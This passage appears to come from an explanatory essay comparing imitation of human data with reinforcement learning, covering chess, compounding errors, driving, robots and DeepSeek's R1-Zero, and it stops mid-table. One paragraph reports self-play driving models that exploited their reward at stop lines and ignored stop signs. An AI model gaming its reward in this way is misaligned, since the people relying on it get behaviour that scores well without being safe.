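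In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), the demonstrator was far above the human level. Ruoss and colleagues took positions from human games on Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a very strong chess engine, evaluate every legal move. They then trained networks with 9 million parameters on one of three targets:

- *The best move.* The network learns by log loss to name Stockfish's choice, which is behavioural cloning.
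- *The value of a position.* The network predicts Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning from there.
- *The value of a move.* The network predicts the same estimate for a position and a possible move.

With 40 million training examples each, the two value networks finished 264 and 252 Elo points above the move-copier in a tournament. A 264-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 82 per cent against the lower-rated player.

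None of the networks used RL, so this result doesn't show imitation losing to RL. All three learned from the same engine, so the demonstrator's level can't explain the gap. Log loss itself can't explain it either, because in a separate test, value networks trained with ordinary log loss over ranges of winning chances solved 80.6 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, against 82.0 per cent with the loss that Ruoss and colleagues preferred.

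Their main explanation is that the best move alone omits most of what Stockfish computed. Knowing that the engine moved its knight doesn't tell you whether the second-best move was almost as good or would have lost the queen. They suspect that training on the engine's probabilities for all the moves would largely close the gap, but did not test this.

Other entries in the comparison suggest that some of the gap would remain. AlphaZero's move-suggesting network, which learns from the search's probabilities for every move, had a rating of 1,777 when playing on its own, while AlphaZero's value network had 1,992. Part of the value network's lead likely comes from extra computation. To choose a move, a value network has to assess every legal option, about 30 in a typical position, whereas a move-suggesting network runs once. In Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method,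 the value network took 117 milliseconds per move and was 126 points stronger than the move-suggesting network, which took 4.

Human game records lack the same information, and it is harder to add. They contain the moves people chose and the result, but not how good the other 29 moves were. Unlike value prediction, though, copying did teach the network which moves are legal. The copying network's top-ranked move, out of all 1,968 that the notation allows, was legal in 99.5 per cent of test positions. The move-value network's was legal in only 0.5 per cent, because its training had not included illegal moves. In chess a short program can supply the list of legal moves. No such program exists for writing or conversation, so a model has to learn from people which options are sensible.

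The experiment also gives an idea of how close a student gets to a very strong teacher. The largest network, which had 270 million parameters and was trained on move values, reached grandmaster level in fast games against people on Lichess. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2,299 without search, and the Stockfish that had labelled its data was rated 2,711 with search. Ruoss and colleagues thought such a network was unlikely to significantly outperform its teacher.

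### How an imitator can outplay its teachers

People make different mistakes, and an imitator can take advantage of this. Suppose that in every position each player chooses the right move 60 per cent of the time and each of four wrong moves 10 per cent of the time. As on the 60/40 question, a perfect imitator that samples from its probabilities does no better than its teachers, but one that always chooses the most probable move is right every time.

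There are settings in between. The sampling temperature $\tau$ changes each probability $p_i$ to

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the likelier moves. In the example, at a temperature of 0.5 the imitator is right $0.36/(0.36+4\times0.01) = 90$ per cent of the time. The right move doesn't need a majority, because if players found it only 20 per cent of the time and spread their errors over 16 moves at 5 per cent each, it would still be the most probable move. Like voting, the method fails when the players share the same mistake.

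In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters to continue written records of games, using only games between Lichess players below a certain rating. The models never saw the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Zhang and colleagues then measured each model's strength over 300 games against Stockfish at three of its easier settings.

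At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 reached ratings of about 1,500. A player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93 per cent, so the first model should beat even the strongest players it was trained on nearly every time. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players.

They also proved that, under simple assumptions, the low temperature is necessary for the model to outperform the best expert. If every expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer to any question, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 gets the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score.

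Most of the improvement came from a few critical positions. Lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's winning chances by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players do reasonably well until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways. A player who blunders on 2 per cent of moves has a 55 per cent chance of blundering at least once in 40 moves. Removing rare errors can therefore change the result of a game without changing the typical move much. The model trained on players rated up to 1,000 still chose Stockfish's top move less than 30 per cent of the time.

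The third model may have failed to improve on its teachers because they had too many weaknesses in common. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of stronger players, at least in positions common enough to compare. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of 1,500-rated and 2,000-rated players. Beyond some level, players lose because of things that hardly any of them know, and voting can't supply that knowledge. But none of the three models got much beyond 1,500, so the limit might also lie partly in using a small model that plays without seeing the board. Training the same model on the games of much stronger players would help to tell the two explanations apart.

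Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find new solutions beyond a human expert's. A move that no player in the data considers will never be the most probable one. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, came to prefer corner sequences that Go players had not known.

### Combining what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues describe two further ways a model can outperform its individual teachers. They invented a world of fictional people and places, had simulated experts write paragraphs about it, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on those paragraphs. Each expert knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest.

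Abreu and colleagues first confirmed the effect of scattered errors. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The experts' errors in this experiment were independent, which the researchers admit is unrealistic because people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions.

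If people write mostly about what they know, the model can do well even so. Imagine a lawyer and a doctor who are each right about 90 per cent of questions in their own field and 50 per cent in the other's, so that each averages 70 per cent over both. If the lawyer writes 90 per cent of the text about law, and the doctor 90 per cent of the text about medicine, then an imitator at temperature 1 gets

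$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.5=0.86$$

in each field. It beats both teachers without any voting. This doesn't contradict the proof about temperature, which assumed that both would write equally often about everything. In the fictional world, models reached high accuracy in this way even when each expert knew only a small part of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they kept closely to their subjects.

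The remaining method is to combine facts. One person may know which company employs Anna, and another may know which city that company is in. Neither can say which city Anna works in, but a model that has learned both facts might. Abreu and colleagues expect this when combining the facts is simpler for the model than memorising separate answers. Of their three methods, this is the only one that lets a model give answers nobody in the data could have given.

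For naturally occurring data, these results mean that the demonstrators' level differs for breadth and depth. A model trained on the web learns from millions of people and can already discuss more subjects than any one of them, so the ceiling on breadth is very high. But on a hard problem that only a few people in the world can say anything useful about, neither voting nor choosing specialists takes the model beyond those few.

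### The best human, and humans with help

Hubinger and colleagues expected prediction to fall behind beyond the level of a group of highly capable people, which is often called "max human". This level is far above the average writer's, because a model that predicts text well can continue both a leading mathematician's proof and a struggling student's. The limit is generous, since few employers can have the world's best specialist on every task, and a model can also work faster and run in many copies.

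Asking the model for better work than people could do creates a problem, because the model predicts what would plausibly appear in the world, and the plausible author of a superhuman document is an AI system. Suppose that people write 99 per cent of the documents on some topic and AI systems write 1 per cent, and that one in a billion of the human documents meets the developer's standard, compared with one in a thousand of the AI ones. A document that meets the standard then has about a 99.99 per cent chance of having come from an AI. The developer, who wanted the work of an exceptionally able person, instead gets a prediction of what some unknown AI system would write. The model might well be able to produce such a document, so this limits what developers can safely ask of it as well as what it can do.

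Another answer is to change whom the model imitates. In Christiano's "iterated amplification", a person answers hard questions with help from copies of the current model. The developer trains the model to imitate the assisted person, gives the person copies of the new model, and repeats.

Suppose a person can, in one hour, split a question into five parts and combine the answers, and the first model is as good as a person working alone for an hour. If the model answers the five parts, the person's combined answer represents six hours of work. Once the model can imitate that, the next round's answers represent $1+5\times6=31$ hours, and the round after that $1+5\times31=156$. The model still trains by log loss on what a person did, but the demonstrations get better each round.

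AlphaGo Zero has the same structure, with the search in place of the assisted person. Its success shows that repeated imitation can improve a model a lot if something makes each demonstrator better than the last model. But the search could check moves against the exact rules of Go. A person who combines five partial answers has to judge whether they are right and whether the question can be split that way. If the model copies a mistake, it also affects the help the person gets in the next round.

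Assisting people is also harder than it sounds, because the best help depends on what the person can do with it. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) studies this in chess. It uses a model trained on human games to estimate what a player will do next and how the game will turn out if they continue at their own level. Stockfish estimates the outcome under near-perfect play, which can be very different. For example, a sacrifice that wins only if the player finds five precise moves afterwards may be terrible advice for a beginner, even if it would be good advice for an engine.

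Christiano's scheme needs demonstrations made specifically for it, but ordinary web data increasingly includes writing and code that people produced with AI. An imitator trained on this data could exceed what people can do alone, though part of the gain would come from the assistants' own task training.

### Learning without human data

Some sceptics would rather leave out human data altogether. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have started a company called Oak Lab. According to Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they want to build agents that keep learning from their own experience "rather than from us". Sutton says language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They think the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that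 an agent has to keep updating what it has learned.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, has held a similar view for years. In *AlphaGo Zero*, the announcement of that program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable. In a 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton argued that the knowledge available from human data was approaching its limit in fields such as mathematics, programming and science. They pointed out that new theorems and discoveries are not in the data yet. They proposed that agents learn mainly from the consequences of their actions, with rewards from measurements of the world rather than people's opinions of each action.

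Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that plans to use no human data. It intends to build "superlearners" by reinforcement learning (Adshead, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, 2026). By September 2026 the company was valued at $5 billion and aimed to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026).

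Silver and colleagues make a strong case against relying only on human data, but a weaker one against using it at all. Go shows that a program can discover things people had missed in thousands of years of play, and that it can play better while predicting human moves less well. But AlphaGo Master started from human games and still went far beyond them, and language models that began with human text solved famous open math problems in 2026. Silver and colleagues reported that pure RL took only a few more hours to train in Go than learning from human games did, but leaving out human data could be an enormous handicap in language, where RL can't get started from random text.

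### What Go provides and most tasks don't

The usual reply to the argument from games is that games suit reinforcement learning unusually well. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to generate legal moves, work out the position after any sequence of moves, and score finished games. They described their approach as most directly applicable to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden.

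The exact score matters because RL will exploit any error in it. Even in Go, the scoring rules that people use are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory, so Silver and colleagues trained with different rules designed to score any position. That problem was easy to fix, but nobody has a comparable rule for whether an essay is insightful or a business plan is sound.

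Self-play also keeps the reward informative. A program playing a copy of itself wins about half the time, whatever its strength, and a pass/fail result carries the most information at that success rate. Even a Go program that plays at random therefore gets useful feedback from its first game. A developer can imitate this in other fields by choosing problems of suitable difficulty, but someone has to supply the problems, and the model has to solve some of them.

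Practice on a real-world task can also be much slower and riskier than practice at Go. Each of AlphaGo Zero's moves took about 0.4 seconds, including 1,600 simulated continuations, and nothing in the real world depended on the result. If a task involved an hour with a real customer, 4.9 million attempts would take 4.9 million hours, or about 560 years. Simulating the customer would greatly reduce the time and risk, but the developer would have to build the simulator, most likely by training a model on how people behave. The training environment would then depend on imitation. The problem is worse if, as Sutton believes, no simulator can capture the world, because success in a game like Go, which can be simulated perfectly, is then a poor guide to success outside the simulator.

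Programming and formal mathematics are the tasks most like Go, since a computer can run the tests or check the proof in seconds, so the demonstrators' level is least likely to limit a task-trained model there. Tasks such as teaching a child to read are at the opposite extreme, because one attempt takes months and the result depends on much besides the teaching. For these, a developer has few sources of information as good as the records of skilled teachers, and it isn't obvious how task training could produce a model that competes with an imitator matching the best of them.

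## Errors that accumulate over long tasks

A skilled reading teacher's records show how she responds to children she has taught herself. Within weeks, a model that imitates her will be teaching a child it has already taught, and that child may have misunderstandings her pupils never had. The records don't show how she would respond to such a child, so the model is likely to teach the next lesson worse and add to the misunderstandings.

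Errors can accumulate in any task where one step affects the next. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of her driving rarely show a car halfway off the road. A car trained to imitate her drifts slightly, reaches a position that was rare in the recordings, steers a little worse and drifts further. In language models, researchers call this problem exposure bias. The model trains on text that people wrote, but when it generates text, each new token follows tokens that the model produced itself.

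### The quadratic bound

Long tasks are hard even without this effect. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal error at each step has a $0.999^{1000}$, or 37 per cent, chance of finishing a 1,000-step task. The same is true of a person or a model trained by RL. The argument against imitation in particular is that the error rate rises once the imitator has left the expert's path, because it has never seen how to get back.

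Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much harm accumulating errors can do. The steps below follow the informal version of their argument in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020).

1. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and that in the states she visits, the imitator does something else with probability $\epsilon$.
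2. Until its first mistake, the imitator has done exactly what she would have done, so it is still in a state she visits. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, which is at most $\epsilon$.
3. Assume the worst after that. The imitator never recovers, and it loses one point for that step and for every later one, or $T-t+1$ points in a task of $T$ steps.
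4. Add this up over all the steps at which the first mistake could come:

$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1)\;=\;\frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}\;\le\;\epsilon T^2$$

The table shows the result for an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Steps in the task | Chance of no mistake | Steps lost if it recovers at once | Steps lost if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 0.01 | 0.055 |
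| 100 | 90.5% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 1 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 10 | 9,001 |

Lengthening a task from 10 steps to 100 makes the loss ten times larger for an imitator that recovers from its mistakes, and about 90 times larger for one that doesn't. The second imitator's loss grows more slowly on very long tasks only because it is already close to the maximum possible.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that in some tasks a single mistake can make many later answers wrong. Suppose a model has to report whether a light is on after each press of a switch, using its own previous answer. If it slips once, all its answers are wrong until it slips again. If it slips once per 1,000 presses on average, a formula they quote from earlier work gives about 284 wrong answers in the first 1,000.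 In training, where the model always sees the correct previous answer, the same slip rate would produce about one wrong answer in 1,000.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

An engineer can deal with this by collecting demonstrations in the states that the imitator actually reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm for doing so is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

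1. The expert does the task, and the engineer trains a model to imitate the recordings.
2. The model does the task, mistakes included.
3. The expert looks at the states the model reached and gives the action she would have taken in each.
4. The engineer adds her answers to all the earlier data, trains a new model on everything, and goes back to step 2.

In early rounds the expert can take control for some of the steps, since a poor model would otherwise spend much of its time in states that a better one will never see. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed earlier methods. Leaving out a constant, they prove that with enough rounds

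$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;u\,T\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the lowest error rate a model of this kind could achieve over the states from all the rounds. It may be higher than before, because the model has more kinds of state to learn. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can reduce performance if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If she can always steer the car back within a few steps, $u$ is small and the model's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If a wrong action can send the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that, in the worst case, no method that consults the expert can improve on behavioural cloning.

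A model trained with DAgger still learns only by imitation, without a reward. So where DAgger works, the problem was the choice of demonstrations, not imitation itself. But DAgger can't rely on naturally occurring data. Mathematicians don't normally write down how they would continue a proof after a model has made a mistake halfway through, so a developer would have to pay them to do it in every round of training.

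### Why log loss may avoid the dependence on length

The quadratic bound describes how errors grow with the length of the task, for a given error rate per step. Foster and colleagues showed that the bound is too pessimistic for a model trained by log loss, because longer demonstrations also contain more information.

A flawed model has more chances to fail on a longer task, but each demonstration of that task also makes the flaw easier to detect with log loss. Suppose log loss is used to choose between a model that copies the expert perfectly and one that gives a wrong action a probability of 0.001 at every step. On a recording of 1,000 steps, the perfect model gives the expert's actions a probability of 1 and the flawed one gives them 0.37. Over ten such recordings, the flawed model's probability falls to 0.00005, so log loss clearly favours the perfect model. With recordings of ten steps,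 it would take 1,000 of them to reach the same probability.

For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{expert's reward}-\text{model's reward}\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training chooses among, and $R$ is the highest possible total reward. The length of the task does not appear. With a maximum reward of 1, a million candidate models, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta$ at 5 per cent, the model falls short of the expert by at most 0.014 on average, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand. (A real network has vastly more possible settings than a million, so the figure is only an illustration.)

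The proof counts the attempts in which the imitator disagrees with the expert at least once, instead of counting every step where they disagree. The two pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. Recordings of the expert can therefore be used to estimate how often the imitator will disagree with her when it acts alone. If it does so at some point in 1 per cent of attempts, it loses on average at most 1 per cent of the maximum reward, even if it never recovers.

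Several conditions have to hold:

- *The model can represent the expert.* Some setting of its parameters must reproduce her behaviour exactly.
- *The same parameters serve every step*, as they do in a language model. If each step had its own separate model, the number of possible combinations would grow so fast with length that the bound would grow too.
- *The total reward has a fixed maximum.* If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals the number of steps, and the shortfall can grow in proportion to length. That is still better than quadratic growth.
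- *The expert is consistent.* People often aren't, and with a variable expert the guarantee is weaker. Cutting the shortfall to a tenth can take 100 times as many demonstrations instead of ten. If every step also earns a point, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length.

Foster and colleagues show that consulting the expert has no general advantage over log loss when the model can represent the expert and shares its parameters across steps. It can still help on particular tasks. In one of their examples, the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but a simple second action can correct any mistake in it. An imitator that has only recordings needs a lot of data to copy the first action, whereas DAgger quickly learns the second. This resembles Hubinger and colleagues' worry about fiddly details, since log loss trains the model to copy a pattern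 that doesn't affect the result.

In their experiments, Foster and colleagues trained networks by RL to serve as experts, then trained new networks of the same design to imitate them by log loss, varying the length of the task. They rescaled the rewards so that longer tasks did not offer more total reward. The imitator's shortfall did not grow with length for a simulated walking figure or the Atari game Beamrider, but it did grow in a task that involved closing a string of open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attributed this to the expert network, which had to be more complex to handle longer strings. Since the imitators had the same design as their experts, they could in principle match them exactly, which is not guaranteed for a model that imitates people.

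### When the model cannot represent the expert

Rohatgi and colleagues studied models that cannot fully copy the expert, either because they are too small or because they lack information the expert had, such as something a driver could see but the car's sensors could not. They found that the error again depends on the length of the task, even when the developer has unlimited data and a much better model is available.

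A simple example shows how log loss can choose the wrong model. Suppose neither of two models can match the human text exactly:

- Model A predicts 999 texts in 1,000 perfectly. On the remaining one it is hopeless, and loses an extra 5 nats on every token.
- Model B is nearly right everywhere, but at each token it has a 0.4 per cent chance of writing something wrong.

A's extra loss averages 0.005 nats per token and B's is about 0.004, so B scores better on log loss. More data would not change this ranking, because these are the true average losses. B has a 96 per cent chance of getting through ten tokens without an error, but its chance falls to less than 2 per cent over 1,000 tokens, where A is still right in 99.9 per cent of cases.

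Rohatgi and colleagues show that if the best available model has a squared Hellinger distance of $\epsilon^2$ from the demonstrators, training with log loss may produce one whose squared distance is around $\epsilon^2H$, where $H$ is the number of tokens. Ignoring constants, a best possible distance of 0.01 could become 0.32 over 1,000 tokens. Quality can fall below the demonstrators' by at most this distance, so the shortfall could be up to 32 percentage points instead of 1.

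They call this the "next-token prediction barrier". Any training target that adds up a separate loss for each token can lose a factor of about $H$ in this way, including those that DAgger and similar methods use. A known statistical method can avoid the problem using the same data, but it requires too much computation to be practical. For a simplified class of language models, they prove that no efficient algorithm can do much better than the barrier, under a standard cryptographic assumption. With a vocabulary of two tokens, extra computation can reduce the factor from $H$ to about $H/K$ for any fixed number $K$.

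These are worst cases, and we can't infer from them how badly errors accumulate in an actual language model. They do give a reason to expect likelihood training to improve with scale, because a larger model can usually come closer to human behaviour. But the same distance from human behaviour can reduce performance much more on a long task than on a short one, so a model may look competitive on short answers well before it is competitive on a week's work.

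### Driving

The best-known driving comparison is by now a few years old. At Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. They trained four kinds of model:

- *Behavioural cloning* copied the recorded actions by log loss.
- *Closed-loop imitation* practised in a simulator and learned to make its own drives resemble the human ones.
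- *RL alone* received a reward for keeping clear of other vehicles and the edge of the road.
- *Imitation plus RL* combined log loss with that reward.

A model failed a test if it hit something or left the road within the ten seconds. The table gives the results after training on the most difficult tenth of the data, the training set that produced the best results overall across the methods.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, against the human driver |
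|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus RL | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The paper's headline result is that imitation plus RL reduced failures by more than 38 per cent compared with closed-loop imitation on the hardest scenes. On the full mix of scenes, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often, though the difference is within the variation between training runs. It also drove further, which gave it more chances to crash.

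The comparison between the two imitators is the most informative about accumulating errors. Neither received a reward, but the one that practised in the simulator failed about a third less often on the full mix. Some of that gap may come from design, since the behavioural cloner had to choose from 217 preset combinations of steering and acceleration. Its results also depended on the training data. It failed on 9.74 per cent of the hardest scenes when Lu and colleagues trained it on everything, and on 5.79 per cent when they used only the most difficult tenth. Adding a reward improved results further on dangerous scenes, where good human examples are scarce.

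Ten seconds is also a short time for errors to build up. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so they couldn't react if the model's car was not where the human's had been. Their inability to react explained 15 of 40 sampled failures for imitation plus RL and 6 of 40 for closed-loop imitation, which suggests that the test was harder for models that drove differently from people.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) used no human driving data in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. They built a simulator, Gigaflow, in which one small network controls up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on a shared map. The reward covers reaching a destination, avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane, with penalties for running red lights and harsh acceleration. Each road user weights these terms differently, so some drive cautiously and a few go against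 the traffic. Some also brake at random or temporarily fail to see other vehicles. Because the network trains in situations that it and its copies have created, it gets plenty of practice at recovering from mistakes.

Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. It took under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors and cost less than about \$8,000. The network then beat the best previous results on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On one benchmark, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 recorded traffic scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it could have avoided only five of the collisions. In long simulated drives, it averaged 17.5 years between incidents.

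This is strong evidence that RL can produce a good driver without imitation when someone can write down the reward and simulate the road. It is weaker evidence that imitation falls short, because several of the programs the network beat were hand-designed and had not learned from people. The 17.5-year figure also comes from traffic made up of copies of the same network, set to drive cautiously. On a test of how closely simulated traffic matches recorded human behaviour, the network scored close to the leading models, most of which had learned from human data.

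Later attempts show that results depend heavily on the details of the setup. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a project that builds on Gigaflow's ideas, with the aim of driving in Tartu, Estonia. The project's models trained only on a map of that city and did worse than Gigaflow on two of the same benchmarks. They exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other cars to make way.

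A driving model trained only with copies of itself may also settle on conventions that people don't share. For example, driving on the left is as safe as driving on the right if everyone in the simulator does it, but a model that learned to drive on the left would be dangerous in France. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by adding an imitation term to self-play. The method needed only 30 minutes of human driving, while comparable imitation methods use about 1,250 hours. The resulting models coordinated well with recorded human drivers they had not trained on. In this setting, the models learned what other people expect from human data and most other driving skills from self-play.

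### Robots that practise

A robot making espresso has to fill and tamp the coffee, lock it into the machine, and pour and serve the drink, all within 200 seconds. Its arms take 50 commands a second, so an attempt can involve up to 10,000 commands. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reports that with demonstrations alone it is not hard to get a robot to succeed half the time, but very hard to get it to succeed every time. Over 10,000 commands, a 50 per cent success rate corresponds to one fatal error in about 14,000 commands, and a 90 per cent success rate to one in about 95,000. So a robot that succeeds half the time already recovers from nearly all of its small errors, but a usable one has to be more than six times as reliable.

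In *π*0.6*, the company's researchers Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) tried to close that gap with practice. They began with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and fine-tuned it on further demonstrations of each task. The robot then made its own attempts, while people recorded whether each one succeeded and, on some tasks, took over to correct mistakes, much as in DAgger. The team trained a second network to estimate how many steps remained until success, and used its estimates to label each action as better or worse than a set standard. They then trained the robot's model on all the data, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. When the robot is put to work, the model is given the "better" label so that it produces actions of that kind.

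On espresso and on folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The tasks responded differently:

- *T-shirts and shorts.* The success rate was already close to its maximum after the demonstrations. Two rounds of 300 attempts, without human corrections, still raised the number of successes per hour by 50 per cent.
- *Cardboard boxes.* Each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Output fell after the first round, then reached twice its starting level after the second.
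- *A shirt collar that had to face up.* The starting position was one from which the earlier model often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts and no corrections, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

This supports the top-up claim, but the final model had hundreds of extra attempts to learn from, and spending the same hours on new demonstrations might also have helped. Amin and colleagues did give the same robot data to two other training methods. One gives little weight to poor actions, so it amounts to imitating the better ones. It reached a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly, so extra data alone doesn't explain the gain in speed. The other, a standard RL algorithm called PPO, also did far worse, possibly because it is designed to learn from fresh attempts rather than a stored collection. The result therefore supports one way of using reward rather than RL in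 general.

The team also found that taking over from a moving robot is disruptive and that even experts don't do it consistently. Human corrections helped with large mistakes but did little for subtler qualities such as speed. DAgger's guarantee assumes that the expert chooses good actions in every state the learner reaches, which is hard to do when taking over a robot partway through a task such as folding a shirt.

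Physical Intelligence has since turned to the parts of a task that require the most precision. Its *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives the example of a screwdriver, which is easy to pick up but much harder to line up quickly with a tiny screw. The paper presents RL as a way to refine movements that are difficult to learn from demonstrations alone.

### Language-model agents

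Rohatgi and colleagues note that some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have suspected that accumulating errors fundamentally limit models that predict the next token. The theory supports this only for models that can't match their data, and the size of the problem depends on how often a mistake is unrecoverable. One advantage a language model has over a self-driving car is that its training text includes people making mistakes and recovering from them, as when a programmer on a forum tries a fix, gets an error message and undoes it. Finished work such as a published proof usually leaves this out, which fits DeepSeek's complaint that human solutions lack reflection and checking.

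There is also evidence that log loss can teach an agent to finish long tasks. Fixing a bug in a large project takes many dependent steps, and the model in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* learned to do it from supervised fine-tuning alone. It imitated recordings of another model, which probably included wrong turns and recoveries that human records often lack. If so, training on records of people's false starts might also reduce accumulating errors.

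Elicitation can also help. Take the agent that makes one fatal error per 1,000 steps, and suppose its user can check the work after every 100 steps and go back to the last good version if something is wrong. Each block of 100 steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time. With up to three tries per block, the chance of finishing all 1,000 steps rises from 37 per cent to about 99 per cent. This requires a reliable check on unfinished work and a way to undo mistakes. A coding agent can run tests and restore its files, but a robot can't undo some physical mistakes, such as spilling coffee.

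## What task training adds to a model trained on human text

With the same model, a coding agent finishes far more long tasks if its user tests the work every 100 steps. Some of what RL adds could be this kind of reliability, which a user can also get by checking and retrying. RL might also give a model abilities that no amount of retrying would bring out, which would make the top-up claim much stronger. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether RL adds such abilities.

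### RL without demonstrations

R1-Zero is the best-known test of RL on a model that was not first trained on demonstrations prepared for the task. Its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. DeepSeek then gave it a short instruction to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between tags, and ran the usual RL loop with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each. A program gave equal weight to correct answers and correct format when assigning rewards.

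The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), uses the average reward of the 16 attempts as its baseline and divides by their standard deviation. As *DeepSeek-R1* sets it out, an attempt with reward $r_i$ gets the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets 3.87 and the others get −0.26, so a rare success counts for more. DeepSeek also limited how far a single update could change an attempt's probability, and added a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. It replaced that copy every 400 steps, so the model could still end up far from where it began.

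During RL, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 with one try per problem rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent. The starting score matters as much as the final one, because it meant RL had correct answers to reinforce from the first step. If a model solves a problem 15.6 per cent of the time, 16 attempts will include at least one success 93 per cent of the time.

The attempts also grew much longer. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length both jumped. The model increasingly went back over its own steps, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. Part of the gain therefore comes from using more computation on each answer, which the model learned to do without anyone showing it how. Its reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

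R1-Zero shows that a developer with a good base model, hard questions and a reliable checker doesn't need demonstrations of reasoning. But RL may not have created the ability to reason, since DeepSeek concluded that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning.

A later step in the same project supports that reading. DeepSeek fine-tuned a copy of the base model on a few thousand of R1-Zero's tidied-up attempts. This copy scored 59.0 per cent on AIME before any RL and 74.0 per cent after it. Training with log loss on a few thousand examples therefore gave about 70 per cent of the improvement that RL had given R1-Zero, although those examples existed only because RL had produced them.

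### What the base model can do with more attempts

If RL mainly makes existing abilities reliable, a base model should catch up with the RL-trained model when it gets many tries. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In their most controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, then tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

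| RL steps | Omni-MATH, 1 try | Omni-MATH, 256 tries | MATH500, 1 try | MATH500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
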